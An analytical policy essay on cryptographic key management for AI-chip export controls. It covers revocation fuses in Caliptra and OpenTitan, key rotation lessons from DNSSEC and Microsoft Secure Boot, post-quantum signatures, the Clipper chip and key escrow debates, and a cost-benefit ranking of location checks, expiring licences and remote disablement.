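According to the CHIPS Alliance, the fuses in Caliptra 2.1 include four revocation bits for elliptic-curve keys, four for ML-DSA keys and 32 for hash-based LMS keys. A manufacturer that starts with one of four elliptic-curve keys can therefore replace it three times. *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys*, a guide from the chipmaker Microchip, describes the same limit for any system of this type, which can use only the keys that the maker provided in advance.

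The manufacturer must create every spare key before the first chip ships, because changing the list of keys would change the fingerprint. It must then guard the spares for years, in different places from the key in use, or one break-in could expose them all, as happened at MSI.

Caliptra also has 128 fuse bits that record the oldest firmware version a chip will accept. If each increase burned one bit, a manufacturer could raise the minimum every month for more than ten years. Another fuse turns off the version check, so a chip used for governance would need to leave the factory with that option locked.

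These fuses control keys that approve firmware rather than licences. A licensing circuit could use the same method, but each of Petrie's blocks would need its own keys and fuses, because an attacker could bypass all thousand checks by tampering with a single shared list. The method is ordinary. The Open Compute Project, which develops shared designs for data-centre equipment, requires server components to have a way to revoke firmware that their makers have already signed.

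OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips, has moved towards replaceable keys. According to OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, an earlier version kept public keys in read-only memory, where nobody could update them. The start-up code is still permanent, but it now reads the keys from one-time memory that the manufacturer fills. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* describes key slots that can be empty. This lets a manufacturer give a later batch different keys without redrawing the circuit, as it would have to with Petrie's hardwired design.

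OpenTitan also has separate rules for the chip's current owner. A locked chip rejects any new owner configuration, while a chip in another state accepts an update only for the same owner, such as a change of key. A chip can also end up with no owner and unable to accept one. OpenTitan calls this a "nearly-fatal error state", and the chip then needs help from the organisation that set it up. If, for illustration, one in 1,000 re-keying attempts ended this way, re-keying a fleet of a million chips would leave 1,000 waiting for repair.

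| Where the chip keeps the trusted key | Can the authoriser introduce a new key? | Can the chip permanently reject an old key? |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing key in the circuit | No | No |
| Root key in the circuit, no permanent memory | Yes, a new issuing key | No, it forgets when the power goes off |
| Fixed list with revocation fuses | Yes, but only one made before the chip shipped | Yes, until the spares run out |
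| Firmware | Yes, if the chipmaker signs the update | Yes, if the chip blocks older firmware |

### Why diverted chips may stay free

Lawful owners and the authoriser both want chips to reject a stolen disablement key. But if a licensing key is stolen, the owners whose chips matter most will not cooperate in replacing it. A smuggler's customer can keep a diverted chip offline, refuse every update and continue to load forged licences. A spare key slot doesn't help, because nobody can make this customer burn the fuse that revokes the stolen key.

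The chip could then stay free of control until it wears out. If 20,000 diverted chips ran for another four years, their computing time would be worth about $1.9 billion at today's rental price. The true figure would be lower because rents fall as chips age, but it would still far exceed the $237 million calculated earlier for 180 days.

A customer with forged licences can refuse a replacement licensing key and keep the chip running only if the chip needs nothing besides licences. If the chip also had to install new firmware every three months, as in the guarantee scheme of Petrie and colleagues, a thief with only the licensing key could not sign that firmware. The customer would have to install the chipmaker's update, which could contain the replacement key, or let the chip halt.

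Petrie's alternative block could impose a similar deadline without firmware, although he does not propose this. The block already burns one bit for each licence it accepts, so it could count the licences signed under each certificate. If it accepted only 100 daily licences per certificate, a thief with a copied issuing key could run a diverted chip for at most 100 days. For 20,000 chips, that use would be worth about $132 million. But lawful chips would also stop unless the authoriser used its root key to certify a new issuing key about every 100 days. The operators of the internet's root key already hold key ceremonies about that often, but an authoriser that lost its root key would have little time to find a remedy before lawful chips stopped.

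Rotation, which replaces keys on a schedule even if nobody suspects a theft, would help keep a stolen key from working on chips diverted later. If lawful chips moved to a new issuing key every three months and permanently rejected the old one, a key stolen without detection would soon work only on chips that had left the lawful system before the change. *Rolling the Root Key* (Huston, 2026) gives a more general reason for rotation, which is that an attacker has only as long to break a key as its owner keeps it in use.

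Each rotation also risks an outage, which is why Microsoft had stopped replacing the kind of key that Storm-0558 used. The usual way to reduce this risk is to practise rotating keys. A presentation to South Asian network operators, SANOG's *Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026), calls planned maintenance safer than emergency replacement. An authoriser can practise replacing issuing keys as often as it likes, because they need no new slots. Root keys have only four slots, so it might plan one replacement during the chips' lifetime and save the last two slots for emergencies.

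### When the thief has the root key

A thief with the root key could re-key the fleet by certifying their own issuing key and sending chips a signed order to reject the authoriser's issuing key. Every chip that received the order would then accept licences or commands only from the thief. If the order also set the chips' fuses to the highest generation number they can hold, the authoriser could never issue a higher one.

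As with doctored firmware, the thief would still need a way to get these messages onto lawful owners' chips.

The internet's domain name system has a partial defence against a false root key. According to IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, many of the computers that check its signatures pick up a new root key automatically, but they trust it only after it has appeared, signed by the current key, for a standard period of 30 days. If a thief introduced a false key, the real operator would have a month to notice and object.

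AI chips could likewise wait through 30 days of operation before accepting a new key. But this rule would also delay the authoriser's own emergency replacement by 30 days, and a chip with no outside connection would never receive an objection to a new key.

A better defence would be to store three root keys that belong to different organisations and require two of those organisations to approve any change of root or minimum generation. A thief with one root key could not then re-key any chips, and the other two holders could retire the stolen key.

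An authoriser with a single root key would need another way for chips to identify the genuine key. IANA publishes the internet's root keys as a file, and software makers include them in ordinary updates, so a computer can get the new key without relying on the old one. The equivalent for chips would be new firmware from the chipmaker, as long as the thief had not also taken the firmware-signing key.

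### Replacing the internet's root key

The operators of the domain name system have replaced its root key twice, in October 2018 and October 2026. Both replacements were planned, and neither old key is known to have been stolen. The replacements show how long a careful change takes when thousands of organisations run the computers that must accept the new key.

The first change of the root key was due in October 2017. Resolvers, the computers that look up addresses for users, had recently begun to report which root keys they trusted, but the reports were confusing. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) explains that some resolvers listed keys that the root had never used. Others seemed to have the new key at one moment and only the old one at the next, perhaps because several machines shared an address. The operators postponed the change for a year and used the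 time to reach software developers and network operators who had not added the new key.

The change went ahead on 11 October 2018. ICANN saw no sign that a significant number of users had lasting problems, and it never had to reverse the change. *Analyzing the KSK roll* (2018), published by APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, quotes ICANN as saying it had heard of only two internet providers with outages that might have been related.

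An AI chip authoriser could avoid the confusion of 2017 if each chip signed a report of the keys it accepts. Undoing a key change would be harder for the authoriser than for an internet operator, who can go back to signing with the old key. Once a chip has burned a fuse to revoke the old key, it cannot accept that key again.

The second change was also slower than planned. The operators had intended to replace the root key every three years, but the pandemic disrupted their ceremonies. They generated a new key in 2023 but abandoned it because their HSMs were reaching the end of support. The key that finally entered use dates from 2024.

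| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 26 April 2024 | Operators generate the new key |
| 11 January 2025 | They publish it, signed by the old key |
| 10 February 2025 | Resolvers that follow the 30-day rule begin to trust it |
| 11 October 2026 | The new key takes over signing |
| 11 January 2027 | Planned revocation of the old key |
| 29 April 2027 | Planned deletion of the old private key |

The signing dates come from a presentation to DNS-OARC, a research group for domain name operators, and the generation and deletion dates come from IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*. IANA staff are scheduled to generate the next root key on 30 April 2027, the day after they delete the old one.

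Wessels and Arends found that about 500 days after the new key was published, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had it. Adoption had followed almost the same curve in the earlier replacement. Any resolver that checked signatures and still lacked the new key would have begun to fail on 11 October 2026.

On 15 October, ICANN announced that the key change had gone as planned. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain name registry, JPRS, reports that ICANN had heard of some affected systems and was still assessing them. This is a good early result, but the announcement came only four days after the change, and JPRS doesn't give the number of affected systems.

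Some devices also keep old keys after they are revoked. Wessels and Arends report that about 3.5% of the DNS resolvers in their sample still keep the original 2010 root key, which was revoked in 2019. At the same rate, 35,000 of a million AI chips would still trust a retired key seven years later. The resolvers' operators had no motive to keep the old key, but some chip owners might.

The internet's operators waited 21 months between publishing the new key and using it, but they could have switched early if they had needed to. An authoriser that lost a disablement key could not wait that long, but it could get the same protection by publishing a spare key in advance. It would have to keep the private half of the spare where the thief of the first key could not reach it.

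### Replacing Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates

Microsoft's replacement of its Secure Boot certificates in 2026 carried far less risk of a sudden outage, because computers still start when the old certificates expire. The certificates date from 2011 and are stored in the firmware of nearly every Windows device, according to iTnews' *Windows Secure Boot certificates expire in June, Microsoft warns*. Microsoft issued replacements in 2023 and began distributing them through Windows updates in 2024. Many devices built since 2024 came with the new certificates.

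The three old certificates expired on 24 June, 27 June and 19 October 2026. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Secure Boot update released to all, hours ahead of expiry* (2026) describes a gradual rollout in which Microsoft installed the new certificates on a device only after enough successful updates suggested that it was safe. Some computers first needed new firmware from their manufacturers. A faulty HP firmware update earlier in the year left some users stuck on the screen that asks for their disk-encryption recovery key. Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026) reports that versions of Windows that no longer receive updates did not get the new certificates unless their owners had joined Microsoft's extended support programme.

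Just before the first deadline, Microsoft had made the vast majority of supported computers eligible to have the certificates installed automatically, but it does not appear to have published the share of devices that have them. In July, Windows Latest reported that a meaningful number had not received them when the June deadline passed, and that Microsoft would continue the rollout for months.

Computers without the new certificates still start normally and receive ordinary Windows updates. Windows Forum's *How to Check and Update Secure Boot Certificates in Windows* (2026) confirmed this on 31 October, after the last of the three old certificates had expired. But these computers can no longer receive new entries on the list of forbidden start-up software, because Microsoft now signs the entries with a key they do not trust. They will keep accepting malicious start-up programs that updated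 computers reject.

An authoriser could likewise let chips ignore expiry dates, so that chips that missed a key change would keep working. But a stolen licensing key would also keep working on all of those chips. The internet's root operators accepted the opposite risk. A resolver without the new key stops working properly, but it no longer depends on the old one.

Microsoft's next certificate replacement is stricter. Some Windows devices must install particular updates by 17 May or 19 June 2027 or they may lose access to Windows Update, according to Windows Forum's *Windows Update Certificate Expiry in 2027* (2026). A device that missed its deadline could be unable to download the update that would fix it. An AI chip would have the same problem if it accepted a new certificate only while it had a valid licence, so the certificate loader should keep working after the chip has halted.

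### Quantum computers and a change of algorithm

An attacker with a large enough quantum computer could derive an ECDSA private key from the public key in any chip, so the authoriser would have no break-in to detect. The first evidence might be a valid licence that the authoriser had no record of issuing.

Spare ECDSA keys would not protect against an attacker with a capable quantum computer, who could derive the private half of the root key and of every spare from the public keys stored on the chip. The authoriser also could not safely use an ECDSA root key to introduce its successor, because the attacker could sign a message introducing a different key. The chips need a quantum-resistant way to check signatures before such a computer exists.

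A forged signature helps an attacker only while chips that accept it are still running. Old licences therefore don't have the lasting value of encrypted messages, which someone could record today and might be able to read in 2040. But the chips may run for long enough to matter. Petrie estimates that a hardware design would take two to four years, so if engineers began one in 2027, chips sold in 2031 could still be in use in 2036.

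The most relevant guidance on firmware signing comes from the NSA, which sets cryptographic rules for US national security systems. In September 2022 it published CNSA 2.0, a list of approved methods. It asked for work on firmware signatures to begin immediately and set 2030 as the date for using only the new methods. An AI chip in an ordinary commercial data centre would not have to comply, but designers of security components have followed the list. According to a CHIPS Alliance presentation (2025), Caliptra 2.0 added ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of NIST's main quantum-resistant signature, to meet CNSA 2.0.

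OpenTitan's Earl Grey chip supports hybrid signatures, which combine ECDSA with SLH-DSA (formerly SPHINCS+), a hash-based method designed to resist quantum computers. If a chip requires both signatures, a forger must break both methods, so a flaw in SLH-DSA does not make the chip less safe than it was with ECDSA alone. *Post-Quantum Secure Boot on OpenTitan* reports that the developers put the SLH-DSA check in the permanent start-up code of the first samples. The check takes about 9.3 milliseconds, according to *Landing SPHINCS+ on OpenTitan*. An earlier prototype was about three times slower than ECDSA, but that delay would hardly matter for a chip that checked one licence a week.

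Size would be a greater problem for Petrie's 2025 design. An ML-DSA-87 signature takes 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for ECDSA. If each of a thousand blocks needed its own signature, every renewal would require about 4.6 megabytes of signatures, and each block would need a much larger checking circuit. Petrie's plan to mix several types of block would reduce the total data and circuitry, because only some blocks would need a quantum-resistant method.

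The hash-based LMS keys in Caliptra would work as root keys but not as issuing keys that sign many licences. An LMS key is a tree of one-time keys, and using any of them twice may let an attacker forge signatures. A tree with 20 levels allows about a million signatures, enough for centuries of root certificates but only 46 seconds of licences at 23,000 a second. Backups are also dangerous, because a restored copy might reuse a one-time key. To avoid this, an authoriser can create separate parts of the tree in HSMs at different sites. Thales, which sells HSMs, says Caliptra itself recommends this kind of distributed creation.

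Changing the algorithm across a large system takes longer than changing the key. The internet's new root key uses the same algorithm as the old one, as APNIC notes. Between February and April 2026, ICANN held a separate consultation on a new algorithm. The 12 responses ranged from broad support to technical objections, according to ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026).

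## Do central keys create more risk than they remove?

Splitting, limiting and replacing keys reduce the damage from theft, but the keys can still be stolen. A government that never created a licensing or disablement key would have none to steal. Nvidia argues against creating such keys, drawing on a long dispute about encryption.

### Nvidia's argument and the Clipper chip

Reber argues that sound security layers several safeguards so that no single weakness can shut a system down. A hardwired kill switch does the opposite, because one failure can affect every chip that contains it, and the owner cannot remove it. He points out that Nvidia's processors run CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. He likens a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold, rather than to the feature that erases a lost phone remotely, which the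 phone's owner controls.

Much of the equipment on his list would fall outside a licensing scheme. CNAS would apply licences mainly to specialised data-centre chips, and O'Gara and colleagues cite a figure that high-end data-centre chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. But his point about a single failure still holds for those chips, and a hospital can depend on a distant data centre as much as on its own scanner.

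Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government proposed in 1993. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, explains that the chip encrypted a phone call and also sent a copy of the call's key, encrypted with another key unique to that chip. Two agencies each held half of this unique key. Investigators with authority to tap the call would obtain both halves and combine them to decrypt the conversation. This arrangement is known as key escrow.

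Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found in 1994 that the chip's check on the copied key was too weak. A user could send a false copy that the other phone accepted but that was useless to investigators. This flaw only helped users escape a wiretap, whereas Reber refers to flaws that malicious parties could exploit. In a draft quoted in NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, Blaze wrote that none of his methods let an attacker read encrypted traffic. NIST was defending a government programme, but Blaze's later account is consistent with its statement.

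The equivalent flaw in an AI chip would be a faulty licence check, which would make the control less effective without endangering lawful owners. Critics of Clipper also asked how the government would protect its store of keys. Only AT&T made a full product with the chip, so that protection was never tested on a large scale, and Clipper is poor evidence about the theft of central keys.

### Doors built for governments

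*Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) offers better evidence for Nvidia's position. In it, 15 computer scientists and security experts answer calls from the FBI's director and Britain's prime minister for guaranteed access to encrypted messages. They object that such access would create "concentrated targets", since anyone who stole the investigators' keys could read whatever the investigators could. Engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several holders. But investigators wanted access quickly, which made both precautions impractical.

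Intruders have exploited access systems built for governments before. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people tapped the phones of about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister, through the lawful-wiretap interface of a Vodafone Greece telephone switch. The NSA also found security problems in every switch submitted to it that manufacturers had built to comply with wiretap rules. Abelson and colleagues chose these cases as warnings, so the cases don't show how often such systems fail, although the NSA's result covers its whole sample.

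Their point about speed applies to an authoriser's issuing key and to urgent stop orders, but not to a root key, which can stay offline. Their worry about complexity applies less to chip licensing, which would involve a few chipmakers and one authoriser, whereas guaranteed access to messages would have involved hundreds of thousands of software developers and thousands of police agencies.

Abelson and colleagues also recommend that anyone proposing such a system first publish technical requirements that outsiders can test. Petrie's circuit designs largely meet this recommendation, but the plans for who would hold the keys fall well short of it.

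### How licensing differs from key escrow

A stolen escrow key exposes secrets, including old ones. A thief who had recorded years of encrypted messages could read them all, and nobody could make them secret again. A stolen licensing key reveals nothing about what an owner computes, and re-keying after the theft can still protect lawful owners' chips if the design allows it.

Abelson and colleagues point out that escrow also has to work without the target's knowledge, which makes it harder to test. A licence check, by contrast, can be public, and owners can see it operate every week.

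In other ways licensing is more dangerous than key escrow. If a fire had destroyed Clipper's escrowed keys, investigators would have lost their access to conversations, but the phones would have kept working. Destroying a licensing key eventually stops every chip that depends on it. A thief can also use a disablement key to shut down a data centre, while an escrow key only lets a thief listen to conversations.

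The two schemes also differ in how easily people can avoid them. NIST conceded that anyone who wanted to escape Clipper would use a different encryption device. AI developers have fewer alternatives, because three companies (TSMC, Samsung and Intel) dominate the manufacture of the most advanced chips. But Rohlf (2024) argues that licensing gives no protection unless every sufficiently powerful chip includes it, because an adversary will otherwise use chips without it. Ansari cites conflicting assessments of how soon China could supply its own chips. One places China generations behind in key parts of chipmaking, and another describes Chinese chips that approach recent Western designs. If the second is right, AI developers could soon avoid licensed chips as easily as people could avoid Clipper.

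### Why other states would object

Abelson and colleagues asked whether French and German organisations would use systems that gave the US government access to their data when they could buy local ones without that access. Governments would have the same doubts about chips that a foreign authoriser could stop. Ansari considers this political objection more serious than any technical one. He contrasts remote disablement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites with the consent of its member states and cannot shut down a reactor remotely.

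*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that controls built into American chips could drive customers to suppliers that seem more neutral, perhaps in Europe or Israel. It reports that European and Asian firms marketed their alternatives to the Clipper chip as better for privacy and sovereignty, and that American companies lost business. It also cites a more recent example, the F-35 fighter, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because of American control over its software. Rising costs and a wish for independence also influenced them, so the case is only weak evidence of how a licensing rule would affect chip sales.

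China has already accused Nvidia of hiding an off-switch in the H20 chip, and CSIS expects China to cite even tracking requirements as a reason to buy Chinese chips.

How much this objection matters depends on what the buyer would otherwise get. A German company that can buy unrestricted chips today would lose something under a licensing scheme. A company in a country under an export ban would gain, because a chip that a foreign government can disable is more useful than no chip.

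### What licences could replace

The main argument for licensing in CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) is that American officials can't reliably find out who has a chip after export, so they restrict whole countries. Smugglers can set up a shell company in days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose and blacklist it. In one case, a smuggler bought 2,400 chips through a Malaysian company, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. As algorithms improve, developers also need fewer chips to reach a given capability, so the bans have to cover more and more products.

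With licences, the authoriser could cut off the Malaysian company's chips without affecting other Malaysian buyers. O'Gara and colleagues think that reliable controls could make governments less likely to extend export bans to more countries. They add that governments might need extremely high confidence before lifting existing bans.

CNAS maintains that licensing needs no secret monitoring and no insecure back door. The claim about monitoring is sound, because the authoriser can publish the design and owners can know in advance when a licence will run out. The claim about back doors is harder to accept, because a thief can steal a key even if everyone knows it exists, so Reber's objection to a single point of failure still applies.

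CNAS contrasts Clipper with Apple's Secure Enclave, a component that ensures iPhones load only legitimate system software. Rohlf acknowledges that the Enclave has largely withstood attack in recent years, but he expects a government trying to defeat export controls to spend far more than anyone spends on unlocking iPhones.

Licensing could also help rival states limit AI development together. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that each state would be more willing to accept limits if it could be confident that the others were complying. They also concede that an authority with power over everyone's chips would attract attackers even if it never abused that power.

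### The keys that chipmakers already hold

Supporters of licensing can reply that AI chips already depend on central keys. Chipmakers hold firmware-signing keys, and some firms sell operating licences that let them deactivate certain chip features remotely, according to CNAS. If people already accept those keys, adding one for licensing may seem a small change.

The reply is correct that AI chips are already under some central control, but a new duty to obey licences or stop orders would add more risk than it implies. Each extra user of a key, and each extra request to use it, gives an intruder another opportunity. A firmware-signing key needs only a few users, all inside one company, while a licensing key would also involve regulators, the staff who check applications and perhaps several governments. If a chipmaker released firmware once a month, it would sign 12 releases a year for each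 model. Even Petrie's 2024 design would need about 130,000 licences a day for a million chips.

Licensing would also give the holders of diverted chips a reason to want a stolen key, which they hardly have today.

Stop commands would also make it easier for a thief to get orders to the chips, because owners would have to keep a route open for the authoriser's orders. A thief who has only a firmware-signing key must find another way to reach them.

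### Weighing the benefit against the cost

Whether licensing is worthwhile depends on how its expected benefit compares with its expected cost. If *N* is the chance in a given year that the control is needed, *W* the chance that it then works, and *H* the harm it would avoid, then

yearly benefit = *N* × *W* × *H*

yearly cost = Σ *q*ᵢ*L*ᵢ + *F* + *R*,

where *q*ᵢ is the yearly chance of each kind of compromise, *L*ᵢ is the harm it would do, *F* is the cost of false shutdowns and *R* is the cost of running the system.

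The harm from a stolen licensing key is easy to count twice. Without licensing, diverted chips would run anyway, so a thief who unlocks them mostly removes the benefit of licensing. That loss belongs in *W*, as one of the ways the control can fail. The theft also adds the cost of re-keying and any harm from chips that a government allowed abroad only because it relied on the licences.

The table applies the formulas to expiring licences on a million chips. All the probabilities, harms and running costs are illustrative. The sceptic puts the harm from a week without licences at ten times the $460 million rental value calculated earlier, because customers lose more than the rent. The supporter puts it at twice that value. At the same price, renting a million chips for a year would cost about $24 billion.

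| | Sceptic | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the control is needed (*N*) | 1% | 5% |
| Chance it works (*W*) | 20% | 50% |
| Harm avoided (*H*) | $2 billion | $200 billion |
| Yearly benefit | $4 million | $5 billion |
| Licensing key stolen | 5% × $500 million = $25 million | 1% × $20 million = $0.2 million |
| Licences stop for a week | 2% × $4.6 billion = $92 million | 1% × $920 million = $9.2 million |
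| False shutdowns (*F*) | 0.5% of chip time = $120 million | 0.1% of chip time = $24 million |
| Running costs (*R*) | $100 million | $50 million |
| Yearly cost | $337 million | $83 million |

On their own figures, the sceptic should reject licensing and the supporter should adopt it. The deciding difference is how much harm they think licensing would avoid. If the sceptic accepted the supporter's $200 billion and changed nothing else, the benefit would rise to $400 million a year and exceed the cost. If the supporter accepted the sceptic's $2 billion, the benefit would fall to $50 million a year, less than the cost. No other single change would reverse either conclusion. On the sceptic's other figures, licensing is justified only if it would avoid at least $169 billion of harm. On the supporter's, the threshold is $3.3 billion.

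This result comes partly from the ranges in the table, where the harm varies by a factor of 100 and the chance of success by a factor of only 2.5. But the harm is also the least certain of these values. A large cyberattack might cost a few billion dollars and an engineered epidemic hundreds of billions, and nobody knows which one a model trained on diverted chips would make more likely.

The chance of success, *W*, could matter as much if it were very low. With $200 billion at stake and the sceptic's other values, licensing stops being worthwhile when *W* falls below about 17%. Rohlf's warning about unlicensed chips is relevant to *W*, and so is progress in training. Ansari cites work in which startups trained models of up to ten billion parameters on machines on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. If developers can combine scattered or older chips in this way, requiring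 licences for new ones will stop fewer dangerous projects.

Officials who want central keys may also overstate how often they would need them. Abelson and colleagues recall that in 1992 an FBI unit predicted that within three years investigators would be able to understand no more than 40% of wiretaps. Clipper failed and encryption spread, yet investigators ended up with better surveillance than before. That forecast concerned a different technology, but it is a reason to ask for evidence of need from people who would not run the scheme.

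The table leaves out the effect on exports. If licensing drove foreign customers away and cost American chipmakers $1 billion a year in profit, the sceptic would reject it even with $200 billion of harm at stake, while the supporter would still accept it. But if licensing replaced an export ban, it would increase sales, which would count as a benefit. CSIS and CNAS disagree mainly about which of these would happen, and no country has tried a scheme that could show which is right.

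### When a regulator can cut the power

A regulator that can enter a data centre can switch it off without a key. Ansari classes physical inspection as ready for use now, along with account suspensions, which cloud companies already carry out routinely. All the hardware switches he reviews need further research. On this view, governments should control data centres and cloud companies rather than chips.

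CSIS comes close to this position. It recommends more investigators, more officials stationed in smuggling hubs and a requirement that cloud companies verify high-risk customers, much as banks must. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim go further in an article for CNAS, arguing that America should rent AI chips to China instead of selling them. Rented chips stay in buildings that their owner controls, so the owner can cut off a customer by closing its account.

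Cloud controls also have gaps. A customer can divide a training run among several cloud companies so that each part looks too small to report. Ansari repeats a RAND calculation that BLOOM, an early open language model, could have been trained as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. A thief could also steal a cloud company's administrative credentials and shut out its customers, but the damage would be limited to that company, which could change the credentials on its own machines.

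Physical control is a strong argument against stop commands, because most of the chips that such commands can reach are in known buildings whose operators a regulator can telephone. A stop command would still help if the operator refuses, the building is abroad, or a delay of minutes would matter.

This argument is weak against expiring licences, which mainly target chips in undeclared buildings or in countries that admit no inspectors. Nobody can cut the power to a site they have not found, but a chip there would still stop working when its licence ran out.

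### Ranking four options

The table compares the four main choices. The last column covers only the computing or equipment that lawful owners would lose. Its figures are based on an illustrative 1% yearly chance that someone steals the key and uses it on a million chips.

| Option | Effect on hidden, diverted chips | What a thief could do with the key | Expected yearly loss to lawful owners |
|---|---|---|---|
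| Location checks only | Reveals that they have stopped reporting | Falsify reports | Close to zero |
| Expiring licences | Stops them when their licences run out | Keep diverted chips running | Close to zero, unless someone also destroys the key |
| Reversible stop commands | None | Stop lawful chips for about a week | $4.6 million |
| Irreversible disablement | None | Destroy lawful chips | $250 million |

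Location checks should come first, because they are cheap and chips keep working if the checks fail. CSIS puts the cost at under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of 100 to 500 servers. Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers. The Chip Security Act, which may soon become law, takes this approach.

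CSIS doubts that location checks would achieve much. A chip in Singapore could be working for a Chinese military contractor, and a chip that fails to report might only be switched off or in a data centre with no outside connection. Both points are fair, and the second means that a missing report should lead to an inspection, not a penalty. CSIS also fears that smugglers could fool the checks by routing a chip's replies through other networks. This objection is weaker against checks that time the replies, because a detour adds delay.

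Location checks are this safe only if a chip keeps running when a check fails. Ansari describes a proposal called region locking, in which a chip stops working if nobody can verify where it is. Under region locking, the keys of the servers that confirm locations would be governance keys, and an outage at those servers could halt lawful chips.

**Expiring licences** rank second. They are the only one of the four options that can stop a chip nobody can find, so they are worth their risks if the harm avoided is closer to the supporter's figure than the sceptic's. An unsure government could fund the engineering and tests now and decide later whether to require licences. It should not ship chips with a dormant licence check until it has decided who will guard the key.

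**Reversible stop commands** rank third. The expected loss in the table is small, but it excludes harm to people who depend on the chips, and an enemy would choose the week when a shutdown would do the most damage. For a government that already had inspectors and cooperative data centres, stop commands would add only speed and a way to overrule an operator who refused to shut down. Such a government should therefore first try an emergency telephone line and a legal duty for operators to cut the power.

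**Irreversible disablement** by remote command ranks last. Its expected losses are about $245 million a year higher than those of a reversible command. Even if a disaster would cause $200 billion of harm, the extra loss would be justified only if, at least once in about 800 years, destroying the chips prevented a disaster that pausing them would not. The most likely such case is a data centre about to fall to an enemy, and even that would not need a remote command.

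Permanently damaging a chip is easier to justify as a response to tampering than as a remote penalty. O'Gara and colleagues list tamper responses as drastic as shattering the silicon. If no remote command can trigger the damage, there is no key to steal, and a faulty sensor destroys one device rather than a million.
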